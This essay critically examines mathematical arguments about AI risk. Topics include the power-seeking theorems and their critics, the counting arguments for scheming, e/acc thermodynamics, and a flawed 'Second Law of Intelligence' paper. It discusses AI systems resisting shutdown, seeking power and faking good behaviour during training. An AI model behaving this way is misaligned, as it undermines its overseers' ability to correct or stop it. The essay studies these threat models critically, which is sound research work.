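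Critics reply that the guarantee holds only if its assumptions do, and an assumption can easily fail. Suppose training is meant to lower the loss L = x², starting from x = 1. Theorists often treat training as a smooth flow downhill, and under that assumption x always approaches zero. But a computer takes steps, each replacing x with x − 2ηx for some step size η. If η is 1.1, x goes from 1 to −1.2 to 1.44 and keeps growing in size. The proof about smooth flow is still valid, but it doesn't cover this run. Defenders answer that this is a reason to choose better assumptions and keep checking them, and in this example someone could prove a result for steps instead.

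Researchers publish much of this work as blog posts on the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. One participant complained that the forums lack the standards of machine learning journals, so authors gain status by coining terms, pleasing insiders and using mathematics that impresses readers without yielding a useful claim. The same participant thought fear of catastrophe might restrain authors, since few would want to distract others from a problem they consider so important. Nobody appears to have measured either effect. Eriksson's experiment makes the complaint plausible, though less so for technically trained readers, who are common on these forums.

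The longest comment on Altair's essay came from a critic who blamed the "siren-like seduction quality" of mathematics. The critic argued that people remember the pure mathematics that later proved useful, such as the geometry Einstein needed, and forget the much larger amount that did not. Another commenter answered that most experiments are forgotten too, and that thought alone had led to relativity and information theory. The critic replied that scientists trusted those ideas only after testing them, and added that a theory could already be tested on two kinds of partly intelligent agent, people and language models. Altair accepted that a theory must eventually face such tests, but after more than three years of work did not yet have one ready.

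### After language models

That last objection became much stronger after late 2022, when ChatGPT gave millions of people a capable language model to put questions to. Most safety research moved to experiments on similar models. MIRI announced in 2024 that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, and its agent foundations team left. Yudkowsky had already concluded that superintelligence would probably come too soon for such theoretical work to help.

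Language models also made it possible to test the coherence argument. In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked many models to choose between pairs of outcomes and looked for circular preferences like the fruit trader's. Cycles became rarer as models became more capable, and made up less than 1% of cases in the largest models. This is better evidence for the trend than any money pump story. It is weaker evidence for completeness, because a model forced to pick one of two options will do so even if it has no preference.

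Other links between theory and experiment are looser. One commenter on Altair's essay had predicted that language models would do well at Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of prediction which weighs every program that could have produced the data and favours short ones. The commenter reported that the models apparently do, but called the connection "very loose".

In 2026 a newcomer to agent foundations, who had studied French philosophy in college, wrote on LessWrong that the field sometimes felt like reading Lacan. Sokal and Bricmont had mocked Lacan for his use of the square root of minus one. The newcomer found chains of metaphor with hidden assumptions in the field, and symbols that made a vague idea look exact. One example was researcher Andrew Critch's work on "boundaries". Critch begins with an employee who keeps work and home apart, and later defines a boundary as an approximate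 Markov blanket. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that carries all the information passing between an inside and an outside. If a boss knows about the employee's home life only from what she says at work, her words are the Markov blanket between her home life and the boss.

Critch's definition allows for leaks and measures them in Shannon's units, which addresses the newcomer's worry that it was too precise for so approximate an idea. The definition could therefore be useful if someone applied it to a real system, and whether anyone does is a better test of it than whether the idea started as a metaphor.

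Several readers thought the comparison with Lacan failed. Some said the field's technical papers are concise and explicit, and one said it made little sense to accuse the same people of being both too loose and too formal. The accusation can make sense, though, because Romer used "mathiness" to mean a loose argument with formal passages. The newcomer wanted the field to state its assumptions, not to stop. A reader who liked the mathematics made a more damaging point. This reader said that researchers had spent years on theories meant to apply to any agent and, since 2022, had had machines that at least imitate agents, and asked why so few people had tried the theories on them.

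Funding for theory began to return the same year. In June, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus launched a nonprofit, now called Resolution, on the principle that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". In July, Resolution announced a $160 million grant, $52 million of which depends on hiring and computing needs (*Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*). Irving writes in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that the name refers partly to the resolution of singularities, a technique in geometry for replacing a shape that isn't smooth with one that is, and is also a metaphor for the AI singularity. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 478* that AI agents working for Resolution turned that geometry into 600,000 lines of computer-checkable proof, which took about a week and cost $135,000.

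Another new institute, RESI, takes cryptography as its model. Cryptographers turned the vague idea of secrecy into an exact definition. A code is secure if no efficient attacker, shown one of two messages in coded form, can tell which it is much more than half the time. RESI's founders hope to do the same for safety, and they are right that testing can't rule out a whole class of failures. But their task is harder, because a cryptographer chooses every step of a code, while the developers of a language model don't choose most of what it learns.

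Resolution also hired several of MIRI's former theorists. Gillen, in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, writes that their work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and gives higher priority to efforts to delay it. Resolution expects its proofs to concern toy versions of the problem, and says that an experiment could add confidence even to a formal proof.

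## Theorems about power-seeking AI and how they were read, 2019 to 2026

Omohundro argued that capable AI systems would have a reason to keep themselves running. A broader version of this argument, which Nick Bostrom called instrumental convergence in 2012, holds that some means, such as survival and resources, help with so many different goals that many kinds of intelligent agent are likely to pursue them.

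Bostrom argued from examples that advanced AI would tend to seek power. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a version of this claim for a simplified world, showing that seeking power is optimal for most reward functions. Alexander Turner, the lead author and in 2019 a doctoral student at Oregon State University, revised the paper repeatedly with his co-authors before a leading machine learning conference published it in 2021. Much of the dispute since then has been about what they meant by "most".

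### A choice between four endings

The simplified world is a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and a probability that each action leads from one state to another. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Each state has a reward, and a policy is a rule that says what the agent does in each state. Later rewards count for less, because a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. An optimal policy collects the highest discounted total of any policy.

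Suppose an agent has to choose between shutting down permanently and entering a corridor that leads to three rooms. From the corridor it can go to any room, where it stays forever. The agent is so far-sighted that only the reward in its final state matters. If the rewards for shutdown and the three rooms are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so avoiding shutdown is optimal with probability 3/4.

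Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of shuffling its numbers among the states, so they don't need to assume random draws. With final rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, there are 24 arrangements. Shutdown gets the 4 in six of them, and one of the rooms gets it in the other 18. They say that "most" reward functions favour an action if, in every such family of shuffled rewards, at least as many members favour that action as favour the alternative. This counts each arrangement equally, though they acknowledge in a footnote that some may be likelier than others in practice.

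The proof takes any reward function that makes shutdown best and swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for the first room. The new function makes that room best, and different starting functions always give different new ones, so shutdown can't be best for more reward functions than the first room is. The same reasoning works whenever one set of options contains a copy of another, meaning that the states could be renamed to make the smaller set part of the larger. For a result that holds at every discount rate, everything the agent could do along the way has to match too, which is rare. For agents that maximise their long-run average reward, only the places where they can end up have to match.

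The paper also defines power, as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V* is the highest total reward the agent could collect starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for s, which the agent can no longer affect. E is the average over a range of reward functions, and the fraction in front converts a total into an average per step. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the corridor has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

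An action that gives an agent more power in this sense is not always the best one. On the podcast AXRP, Turner imagined someone who can teleport to every place on earth except one, and who could spend a moment upgrading the ability to include that place. The upgrade increases the person's power but wastes the time of anyone who wants to go somewhere else. In a similar small example in the paper, the route with more POWER is optimal with probability only 1/3. The title's claim therefore holds only under the theorems' stated conditions.

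### Dreamland

Suppose the designers of the four-ending world describe shutdown in more detail, as ten states that differ only in a harmless internal setting. If the rewards of the 13 final states are again independent draws, the best one is a shutdown state with probability 10/13, or about 77%. The machine and its choices have not changed, but the calculation now favours shutting down.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) bases an objection on this in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave. Each state might stand for something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

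Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with two bad options. If they accept the result, they must also accept that engineers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. If they answer that a clever agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same, they give up counting each state separately, which is what made shutdown look unlikely.

Turner had already encountered a version of this problem. The paper uses the game Pac-Man, where ghosts chase the player through a maze. A player who dies immediately ends on one final screen, but one who survives can still reach thousands of others. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked what would happen if every game ended on the same "game over" screen. Turner agreed that far-sighted agents would not necessarily tend to stay alive in that case, and suggested looking at agents that care slightly less about the distant future.

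A defender can reply that the ten shutdown states should all have the same reward, because they don't differ in any way that matters. This brings the probability of avoiding shutdown back up to 3/4. But someone has to decide which differences matter, both among the shutdown states and among the rooms. If the agent doesn't care about the difference between two of the rooms, the probability falls to 2/3. The theorem can't be used to decide which differences matter, because the list of states is one of its assumptions.

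It is still plausible that a machine can bring about many more of the outcomes that goals usually concern if it is running. A machine that values paperclips will get fewer of them if it is off, however many kinds of "off" there are. This is Bostrom's verbal argument, and counting which shuffled rewards favor staying on adds little to it. But the mathematics did show that the argument depends on the list of states, and it made it possible to calculate the figure of 10/13, which nobody could have done from the verbal version.

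### From resisting shutdown to taking over

Thorstad's second complaint is that the theorems support the wrong premise. He separates three claims that writers on AI risk often run together:

- Power would help agents with many different goals.
- Many agents will therefore seek some power.
- They will seek so much that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control of its future.

Thorstad accepts that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for catastrophe needs a claim about permanent loss of control. The theorems about shutdown mostly concern the later question of whether people could switch off a system already trying to take over.

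Turner and colleagues go further in their discussion, writing that agents maximising average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". They also conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others. An early draft had presented the resource claim as a consequence of a theorem. The change was an improvement, but it also confirms that the step from survival to domination is unproven.

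One reply is that a weaker conclusion still matters. Developers rely on being able to switch a system off when other safeguards fail, so a general incentive to prevent shutdown would be a problem even if the system had no wish to rule anyone. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a limited claim of this sort, but notes that it may predict little about what future systems will do. It argues that the prediction becomes more reliable if agents have a chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. This is plausible because such power would seem to help with most goals.

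Another reply, *The Veto Variable* (2026), derives the direction of the incentive from premises about an agent's persistence rather than from a distribution over goals, so objections to the choice of distribution don't apply. But it concedes that a direction without a magnitude gives "an incentive, not a prediction". The same limit applies to Thorstad's bank robber example, since having an incentive to rob a bank doesn't mean someone will do it.

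### Shuffled values and trained agents

Thorstad's most important objection is that we learn little about an agent by shuffling its values. Suppose a man can help an old lady across the road, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to shuffle the four numbers, 18 make a crime his best option. That doesn't mean he is lucky not to be a criminal, because his values came from his upbringing rather than a random shuffle. Adding more crimes to the list would increase the share of arrangements that favour crime without making him any more dangerous.

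Engineers do not choose reward functions at random. Thorstad objected in an earlier working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design the systems. They show at most that designers need to use some judgment. Turner and colleagues had acknowledged that designers try to specify good rewards, but added that this may be hard. It may well be, but the evidence comes from cases in which designers tried and failed, not from the theorem.

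One way defenders have tried to bring the theorems closer to real AI is by dropping the assumption that agents behave optimally, as Turner and Tadepalli did in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They call a decision procedure retargetable if changing its settings can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. Suppose that for each setting that leads to outcome A, there are n ways to rearrange it that lead to outcome B, with no overlaps. Then at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A. For example, suppose Pac-Man can die, eat a cherry or eat an apple, with utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death has the highest utility in two of the six arrangements, and a fruit has the highest in the other four, twice as many.

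This theorem covers far more than the original one, including a procedure that picks one of the three endings at random. That procedure survives two times in three, so it counts as "tending to seek power", although it has no goals and ignores its settings. The conclusion has little to do with motives, because even a random choice usually leads to survival when there are more ways to survive than to die.

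In the more useful part of the paper, Turner and Tadepalli expect that better training methods will be more retargetable, and that the systems they produce will show stronger tendencies to keep options open. They base this on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that is hard because rewards are rare. An older learning algorithm called DQN never gets out of the first room, so no choice of reward could make it seek anything elsewhere, while algorithms that explore better can learn to go wherever the rewards are. Turner and Tadepalli call their expectation speculation, but researchers could test it by training agents of different ability on many shuffled rewards and counting how often they keep options open.

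In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) address where an agent's values come from. They assume that training gives an agent a goal that fits everything it did in training but leaves the rewards of unvisited states open. They then consider a new situation in which the agent can either shut down or go on to states it never saw in training. Because the rewards of those unseen states can be shuffled without contradicting the training data, it is possible to count how many of the resulting goals favour each choice. If the agent could keep returning to any of n unseen states, and cares enough about the future, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals with a definite preference favour avoiding shutdown. With three such states, that is at least 3/4.

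This is a good answer to the charge that the theorems ignore training, because it replaces the set of all goals with the set that training allows. But it still assumes that training picks at random from that set, and Krakovna and Kramar list this among the assumptions they would like others to relax. Their example suggests that the assumption is wrong. In the game CoinRun, an agent was trained on levels where the coin was always at the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end anyway. It had learned the wrong goal, which is a safety problem. But it was following a simple rule carried over from training, whereas an agent with shuffled rewards for the unseen states could have gone anywhere.

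Thorstad expects capable systems to generalise better than this. He asked GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused and explained why. The answer shows that the model could tell what was wrong with the plan. It is weaker evidence of how a system would act during a long task, because describing good behaviour and behaving well are different skills.

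### How people cited the theorems

The theorems soon became part of the general case for AI risk. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote an influential 2021 report on power-seeking AI, mentioned them in a talk about it. He said that, according to formal results, systems with a large class of objectives have a strong reason to reach states with more options. This is a fair short summary of the paper, but it left out that the class consisted of shuffled rewards, which the audience had no way to guess. In 2026, *The Veto Variable* still called instrumental convergence a "central empirical-theoretical result".

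Turner and colleagues warned in their conclusion that the results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent AI will seek power, and noted that trained policies are rarely optimal. But the title includes no such warning, and many more people read a title than a conclusion.

One critic on the Alignment Forum, who had spent more than 40 hours on the paper, was blunter in 2021, writing that nobody should cite it as formal proof of a core alignment argument. The critic complained that readers had to absorb about 20 definitions to find out which environments the theorems covered, and that the paper never stated this simply. The critic also gave two technical examples.

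The first is a car on a one-way street with five parking places, the last of which stands for shutdown. The driver can stay in any place or move on to the next. Leaving the first place is optimal with probability 4/5, because the best place is probably further along. But moving on gives up options, so most drivers should do the opposite of seeking power. Turner replied that most drivers would still avoid ending up in the last place, which is also optimal with probability 4/5. Both calculations are right, but they address different questions, and a reader who knows only that "optimal policies tend to seek power" can't tell which question the paper addresses.

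The second example is a version of Pac-Man in which a ghost moves at random, so the only final screen a policy can guarantee is the one reached by dying at once. The survivor's options no longer contain an exact copy of the dead player's, so the theorem doesn't apply to the game. Turner suspected that a near match would be enough for a slightly weaker conclusion. That seems likely, but the 2021 paper doesn't prove it.

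Turner replied that the advice had been useful for an earlier draft, and that he had since hedged his claims more carefully than most authors do. He agreed that the paper needed to state more clearly when the theorems apply.

### Turner's second thoughts

Turner was slower to accept a criticism from Richard Ngo, another safety researcher. Ngo thought studying optimal policies was misleading from the start, because in anything like the real world an optimal policy would be an impossibly large list of the best response to every situation. He compared this to a cheat sheet, which may give the same answers as skill in a very simple case but is not skill. Turner defended the usual scientific method of starting with a simple model and adding complications later. Ngo answered that some simple models leave out what they are supposed to explain.

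Turner later wrote in a note added to the exchange that Ngo had been right and that failing to listen had been "a serious error" that made his work much less useful.

By 2022 Turner had a more specific objection to his own paper. During training, reward determines how the learning algorithm changes a network's parameters. The trained network need not want reward, just as a student who learned French for good marks need not go on wanting marks. A theorem about which policies are optimal for a reward function therefore doesn't describe what a network trained on that function will try to do. Turner wrote that the 2021 paper makes this mistake "super strongly" and that its sequel does so to a lesser degree.

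He still called the theory beautiful, and thought the sequel was informative about any decision-maker that actually chooses by outcomes, such as how many diamonds an action produces. He also considered the sequel the better of the two papers for explaining the concern to other machine learning researchers. In 2024 he added that he no longer felt so gloomy about the technical problem of alignment.

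Turner also came to distrust the field's vocabulary. In an essay on suggestive names, he revived a 1976 complaint by the computer scientist Drew McDermott that programmers would call a piece of code "understand" and then believe that it understood something. McDermott recommended calling the code "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood anything. Turner's list of dangerous words includes "agent", "reward", "optimal" and "power-seeking".

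His own theorem is a good candidate for McDermott's test. If we rename POWER "G0034" and shutdown "state 4", the result for the example with four endings is that when someone shuffles four different numbers among four boxes, the highest number lands outside box 4 more often than in it. Any alarm has to come from the reasons for thinking the boxes resemble a real AI system's options. In the terms used for Fadli's entropy law, those reasons belong to the mapping, and most objections to the power-seeking theorems are about their mapping.

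### Amodei on "definitive proof"

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published "The Adolescence of Technology". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than its warnings. Amodei takes the risk of power-seeking AI seriously but rejects the view that power-seeking is inevitable. He writes that people who hold this view mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for "definitive proof". In his experience, people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often a clean story turns out to be wrong.

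He singles out the hidden assumption that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. He says Anthropic's researchers have found models to be psychologically much more complicated.

Some readers thought Amodei had missed the point. One argued that the value of power is a fact about the world, visible in markets, biology and computer security, and that present models behave mildly only because they are still weak. Another defended him with the example of a programming assistant. It might understand that taking over the world would improve its chances of finishing a program and still just write the program, because training had shaped it to write code, not to maximise the probability that the code exists.

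Amodei's remark is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the theorems as settling the matter. The theorems make the conceptual argument less vague, but they prove nothing about a language model. His own evidence is also limited, because observations of present models don't show how models with much greater capabilities will behave. His company also sells AI, which gives him a reason to prefer the milder forecast. The second reader's example of a programming assistant is the better argument because it identifies the question that the two sides disagree about and that researchers can study in real models: whether training produces systems that search for the best way to bring about an outcome, or systems with habits that usually bring it about.

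### Counting arguments about networks

The vote among shuffled rewards is a counting argument, in which an outcome is considered likely because most possibilities lead to it. Safety researchers have used a similar argument about scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue its own goals later. Almost any long-term goal would give an AI a reason to scheme, but only a few goals are the ones its developers wanted. Counting goals therefore suggests that training will probably produce a schemer.

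Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope challenged the counting argument for scheming in 2024 by applying the same reasoning to a case with a known answer. A network that has learned to sort pictures into two groups could label 20 new pictures in 1,048,576 ways, all consistent with the pictures it has already seen. Only 211 of those ways get at least 18 right, so if every way were equally likely, a network would do this about once in 5,000 attempts. Real networks do it routinely. Belrose and Pope concluded that the argument for scheming, which has the same form, provides no evidence. Turner, whose theorems also depend on counting, agreed with them about trained networks.

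Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that they had refuted only a bad way of counting. Training sets parameters, so the count should cover ways of setting the parameters, with extra weight for simple programs. Suppose that 100 settings fit the training data, and that 90 of them produce the same simple rule while the other ten each produce a different strange one. Ten of the 11 rules are strange, but 90% of the settings give the simple rule. Counting settings this way correctly predicts that networks cope well with new pictures. Hubinger thought it might still favour schemers, because many simple goals would lead a system to scheme.

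Hubinger is right that the first count was the wrong one, but his reply makes the argument for scheming harder to complete. The argument now has to show that schemers occupy more of the weighted settings than honest systems do, and nobody knows how to measure that for a large model. Until someone does, the count mostly reflects what the person counting already believed about networks. Versions stated in terms of entropy or volume, such as Fadli's, need the same measurement. Belrose and Pope also doubted that a network contains a separate place for a goal, which training could fill with one goal as easily as another.

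### A sceptic's impossibility proof

Sceptics about AI have also produced theorems. In 2024 the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five colleagues announced a proof that nobody can, in practice, create human-like AI by training it on data. They imagined an engineer with ideal learning methods and as many samples of human behaviour as she can use. She has to find a program of limited size that responds to situations as a person might, and the program only has to do noticeably better than chance. They argued that an efficient method for this task would also solve a class of problems that computer scientists believe have no efficient solution. They concluded that the task is intractable, meaning that the time it takes grows beyond any feasible limit as situations become more complex.

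Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, answered the same year that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the data, namely that human behaviour could follow any pattern at all. Proving that no method can learn every pattern doesn't show how hard a particular pattern is to learn. Suppose 20 switches control a lamp. They have 1,048,576 possible settings, and if someone decided by coin toss whether the lamp is on in each, the only way to learn the pattern would be to try them all. If the lamp just follows the first switch, a few dozen trials would be enough.

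Guerzhoy thought a repair faced two obstacles. Van Rooij and her colleagues would need a precise definition of "human-like" to show that human behaviour belongs among the hard patterns. They would also have to account for how real learning systems find some patterns much more easily than others. Belrose and Pope had used the same fact to argue that networks don't choose evenly among all the rules that fit the data.

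Another, simpler reason to doubt the conclusion is that the engineer only has to beat chance, and language models already predict what people will write far better than chance. Writing is a small part of human behaviour, but Van Rooij's proof doesn't use any feature of human behaviour that writing lacks, so if it worked, it should rule out language models too.

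## Thermodynamics in arguments about AI, 2022 to 2026

People who want AI to advance faster have borrowed from science too. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, recounts how a Twitter user with the pseudonym Beff Jezos announced a movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in May 2022. According to Mother Jones, its supporters believe that speeding up profit-driven innovation is morally good and inevitable. By September 2023 the investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan had added "e/acc" to their online profiles, according to The Irish Times' *Tech titans push for their utopia but at what cost* (2023). Using the tag doesn't show that they had read or accepted the movement's physics.

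Forbes later revealed that Jezos was the physicist Guillaume Verdon, and Lex Fridman introduces him that way on his podcast (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*).

### Heat and adaptation

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) offered a "physics-first view" of e/acc. They relied on dissipative adaptation, the physicist Jeremy England's idea about how matter behaves under a continual supply of energy. They argued that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and converts it to more entropy. They presented evolution, intelligence and capitalism as products of this tendency, and wanted people to help it along.

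England's argument starts from a relation that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999. It compares a process with its exact reverse, like a film running backwards. If the process releases heat Q into surroundings at temperature T, then

P(reverse)/P(forward) = exp(−Q/kT),

where k is Boltzmann's constant. For example, a 170-gram billiard ball rolling at a metre per second has 0.085 joules of energy, which friction turns into heat as the ball stops. At room temperature that is about 2 × 10¹⁹ times kT, so nobody will ever see the cloth return the heat and set the ball rolling again.

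Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, used this relation to compare two possible outcomes, A and B, of the same starting state. In simpler symbols than theirs, the result is

ln[P(A)/P(B)] = Δ ln Ω + Δ ln R + ΔΨ − ΔΦ,

where each Δ is the value for A minus the value for B, and

- Ω is the number of microscopic arrangements that count as the outcome;
- R is the probability of going back to the start in the same amount of time;
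- Ψ is the average heat released on the way to the outcome, divided by kT;
- Φ is a correction that grows as the heat becomes less predictable.

The accelerationist argument relies only on Ψ. If the other three terms are equal, the outcome that releases more heat as it forms is more likely, but those terms are often unequal. Suppose outcomes A and B differ only in Ψ and R. If A releases 10 units more heat than B, the heat difference alone makes A about 22,000 times as likely as B. If A is also e¹⁵ times harder to return from, the total is 10 − 15 = −5, and B is about 148 times as likely as A.

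Perunov and colleagues illustrate the effect of heat with a particle that can hop left or right over equal barriers. An outside force then makes the left-hand barrier, and the energy level beyond it, rise and fall rapidly. If the barriers average 10 kT, their formulas give about 27 hops to the left for every hop to the right, and the hops to the left release heat. They chose the force so that the particle would be equally likely to return from either side, and they call this choice a contrivance. The example shows that the effect can occur, but not how often it outweighs the other effects.

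They also acknowledged that the theory was hard to use. Of an earlier version of their formula, they wrote that there were "two significant reasons to doubt that it could be at all useful". The first was that finding R requires the rate of every possible change in the system, so a physicist might as well simulate the whole system. The second was that events too rare to observe dominate the averages. Their final version deals with the second problem by including only likely paths, but it still contains R.

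Ψ is also limited because it counts the heat released while a structure forms, which may differ from the heat the finished structure releases. England warned in 2015 that the most likely result of driving a system is sometimes "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet". A reader quoted the warning in a comment on *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a long critique on the forum LessWrong. The physics is respectable, but even a sympathetic account, *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022), called its link to actual physical systems "still somewhat controversial".

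### From a petri dish to the universe

England's formula applies to a system, such as a petri dish under a lamp, that sits in surroundings at a steady temperature while an outside source does work on it. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* points out that the formula does not apply to the universe as a whole, because there is no known outside source.

Even for a planet, it is hard to make a prediction from the formula. Sunlight that misses a tree warms the soil, so bare ground turns about as much light into heat as ground with a tree on it. Mercury is smaller than the earth but closer to the sun, so it absorbs and releases roughly as much solar energy in total, yet it has no life. To explain the difference, scientists have to study each planet's chemistry, as they would have done without the formula.

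One reader replied that a tree does dissipate more than no tree. The critic thought this depended on details such as the colour of the soil, and that a very dark solar panel connected to a heater might dissipate more than either. Another reader suggested drawing the boundary elsewhere, because dissipation might favour life in some small region even if it doesn't across the whole planet. That may be true, but a theory that holds only for carefully chosen regions can't predict the future of civilisation.

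Black holes are a bigger problem for anyone who takes entropy as a guide, because if more entropy meant a better future, people should be making black holes. By standard estimates, a black hole with the mass of the sun has roughly ten billion billion times the sun's entropy. The critic calculated that throwing nutrients into a black hole would create far more entropy than letting bacteria grow on them.

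*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* says in one place that matter converts free energy to "more entropy" and in another that civilisations convert it to "utility". England's formula has a term for heat but none for utility, so it doesn't help an accelerationist who could argue that the aim is intelligence and growth, with entropy only a by-product. The formula has no term for consciousness either, although Jezos and bayeslord write that unconscious superintelligences would be at a "thermodynamic/evolutionary disadvantage" and so need not worry us. Romer's complaint about mathiness applies here too, because the verbal claims go well beyond what the mathematics covers.

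### From "tends to happen" to "ought to happen"

Even if the physics predicted ever larger and smarter civilisations, it would not follow that people should help to bring them about. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that writers move from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* makes this step by saying that the movement follows the "will of the universe".

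A reader's comment below that text gives a good counterexample. A doctor declines to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe wills her death, and spends the appointment explaining how her body will return nitrogen to the soil. The explanation may be correct, but it gives the doctor no reason to refuse treatment.

According to a contributor to *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, accelerationists sometimes reply that resisting the universe is pointless because resistance will fail. If this were true of AI, nobody would need a movement to speed it up. An accelerationist could consistently say that the outcome is certain but the date is not, just as a patient who would recover anyway may recover sooner with medicine. But they would then need a reason why sooner is better. That reason might be cheaper energy or cures for diseases, which people can debate without thermodynamics.

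Another reply is that cultures compete, so the values that last will be the ones that promote growth. This is only a prediction about what people will come to believe. Values can outlast their rivals without being better, just as the most contagious strain of a disease does.

Jezos and bayeslord borrow a second piece of mathematics, Ronald Fisher's theorem about natural selection, to argue against regulation. The theorem's simplest form is that the average growth rate of a population rises at a speed equal to the variance in growth rates. If two companies of equal size grow at 2% and 10% a year, the average is 6% and the variance is 0.0016, so the average starts rising by 0.16 percentage points a year as the faster company takes a larger share. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that regulation is harmful because it reduces variance.

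The theorem is about growth, though, and regulators usually care about something else. If the faster company grows by dumping its waste in a river, the average still rises. A rule against dumping would slow that rise but could be well worth it. Selection could also favour AI systems that are good at acquiring resources and bad for people, which many who want to slow AI down fear. Jezos and bayeslord are less worried about this, since they profess "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

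Their best argument is much older. They say that regulators can't gather enough information to manage a complicated economy, and that competition finds uses for new technology that no planner would have thought of. Hayek said much the same about prices. The argument is serious, though it doesn't settle what to do about a technology that might cause a catastrophe. It would be just as strong without the thermodynamics, which is decorative by that test.

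### The Second Law of Intelligence

Fadli treats rising entropy as AI systems drifting away from their intended goals, whereas accelerationists treat it as progress. His S, the spread of a system's probability among possible goals, can't measure alignment, because it is zero even when all the probability is on a wrong goal. His reported figures also conflict with one another. The checks that follow are simple arithmetic on those figures and don't come from Fadli or a published critique.

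Under the law, a system's entropy, S, never falls unless someone corrects the system. But a system that gives five goals equal probability already has the highest possible entropy, so any change to those probabilities lowers it. If such a system learned a single wrong goal, its entropy would fall to zero without any correction. Something similar may have happened to the CoinRun agent, which learned to run to the end of every level whether or not the coin was there.

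The simulated model starts with 90% of its probability on the intended goal and an entropy of 0.32 nats. Those figures imply only one other goal, since spreading the remaining 10% evenly over five others would give 0.49 nats. Yet the average run ends at 1.69 nats, which requires at least six goals. The starting and ending figures would be consistent if the model began with extra goals that had almost no probability. But the simulation contains no goals, only an equation for the entropy, S, and nothing in that equation keeps S below its maximum.

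Fadli also ran the simulation with each supposed cause of drift alone. Training noise alone increased S by 0.80, from 0.32 to 1.12, and specification gaming alone increased it by 0.57, to 0.89. Together they increased it by 1.37, to 1.69, which is exactly the sum of the separate increases. The result therefore doesn't support Fadli's suggestion that the two causes reinforce each other.

The reported t statistic of 14.2 is also wrong. Twenty uncorrected runs ended at 1.69 ± 1.08 and twenty corrected runs at 0.00 ± 0.00, so the standard error of the difference is 1.08/√20, or about 0.24, and t is about 7. That would still be very strong evidence that the two groups differ. But they differ because Fadli subtracted a large number in only one of them, so no significance test of this difference could support the theory.

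### How much correction is enough?

The part of the paper that engineers might use is a threshold. Fadli says that alignment work, γ, must exceed

γ_crit = (λ/2) ln N,

where N is the number of parameters and λ measures how sharply the model's output responds to a change in its most sensitive direction. With seven billion parameters and λ = 1.2, this gives 0.6 × 22.67 = 13.6. For two larger systems, a table in the paper lists 29.58 and 37.78, where the formula gives 29.11 and 36.95.

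Those discrepancies are small, but the threshold is about a thousand times higher than Fadli's own equation requires. In that equation, dS/dt = σ − γ, entropy stops rising once γ equals σ, the rate at which entropy arises. In the simulation, S rises by 1.37 nats over 10,000 steps of 0.01 time units each, or about 0.014 nats per unit of time, so a γ of 0.014 would be enough on average to stop the drift.

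Fadli tested only a γ of 20.4. At that rate, the initial 0.32 nats would disappear in fewer than two steps, and S would become negative unless the program stopped it at zero. A γ of 0.05 would also bring the average to zero, in about 900 steps. The simulation therefore does not support the figure of 13.6.

The threshold also leaves out the entropy production it is meant to counter. In a later paper, Fadli estimates entropy production as (η²/2) λ tr(Σ), where η is the learning rate and tr(Σ) is the total variance of the training noise. Halving the learning rate cuts this estimate to a quarter but doesn't change the threshold, which contains neither η nor Σ. The threshold's ln N factor comes from assuming that the number of important directions in a network grows as the logarithm of its size. Fadli acknowledges that this assumption needs a more rigorous justification.

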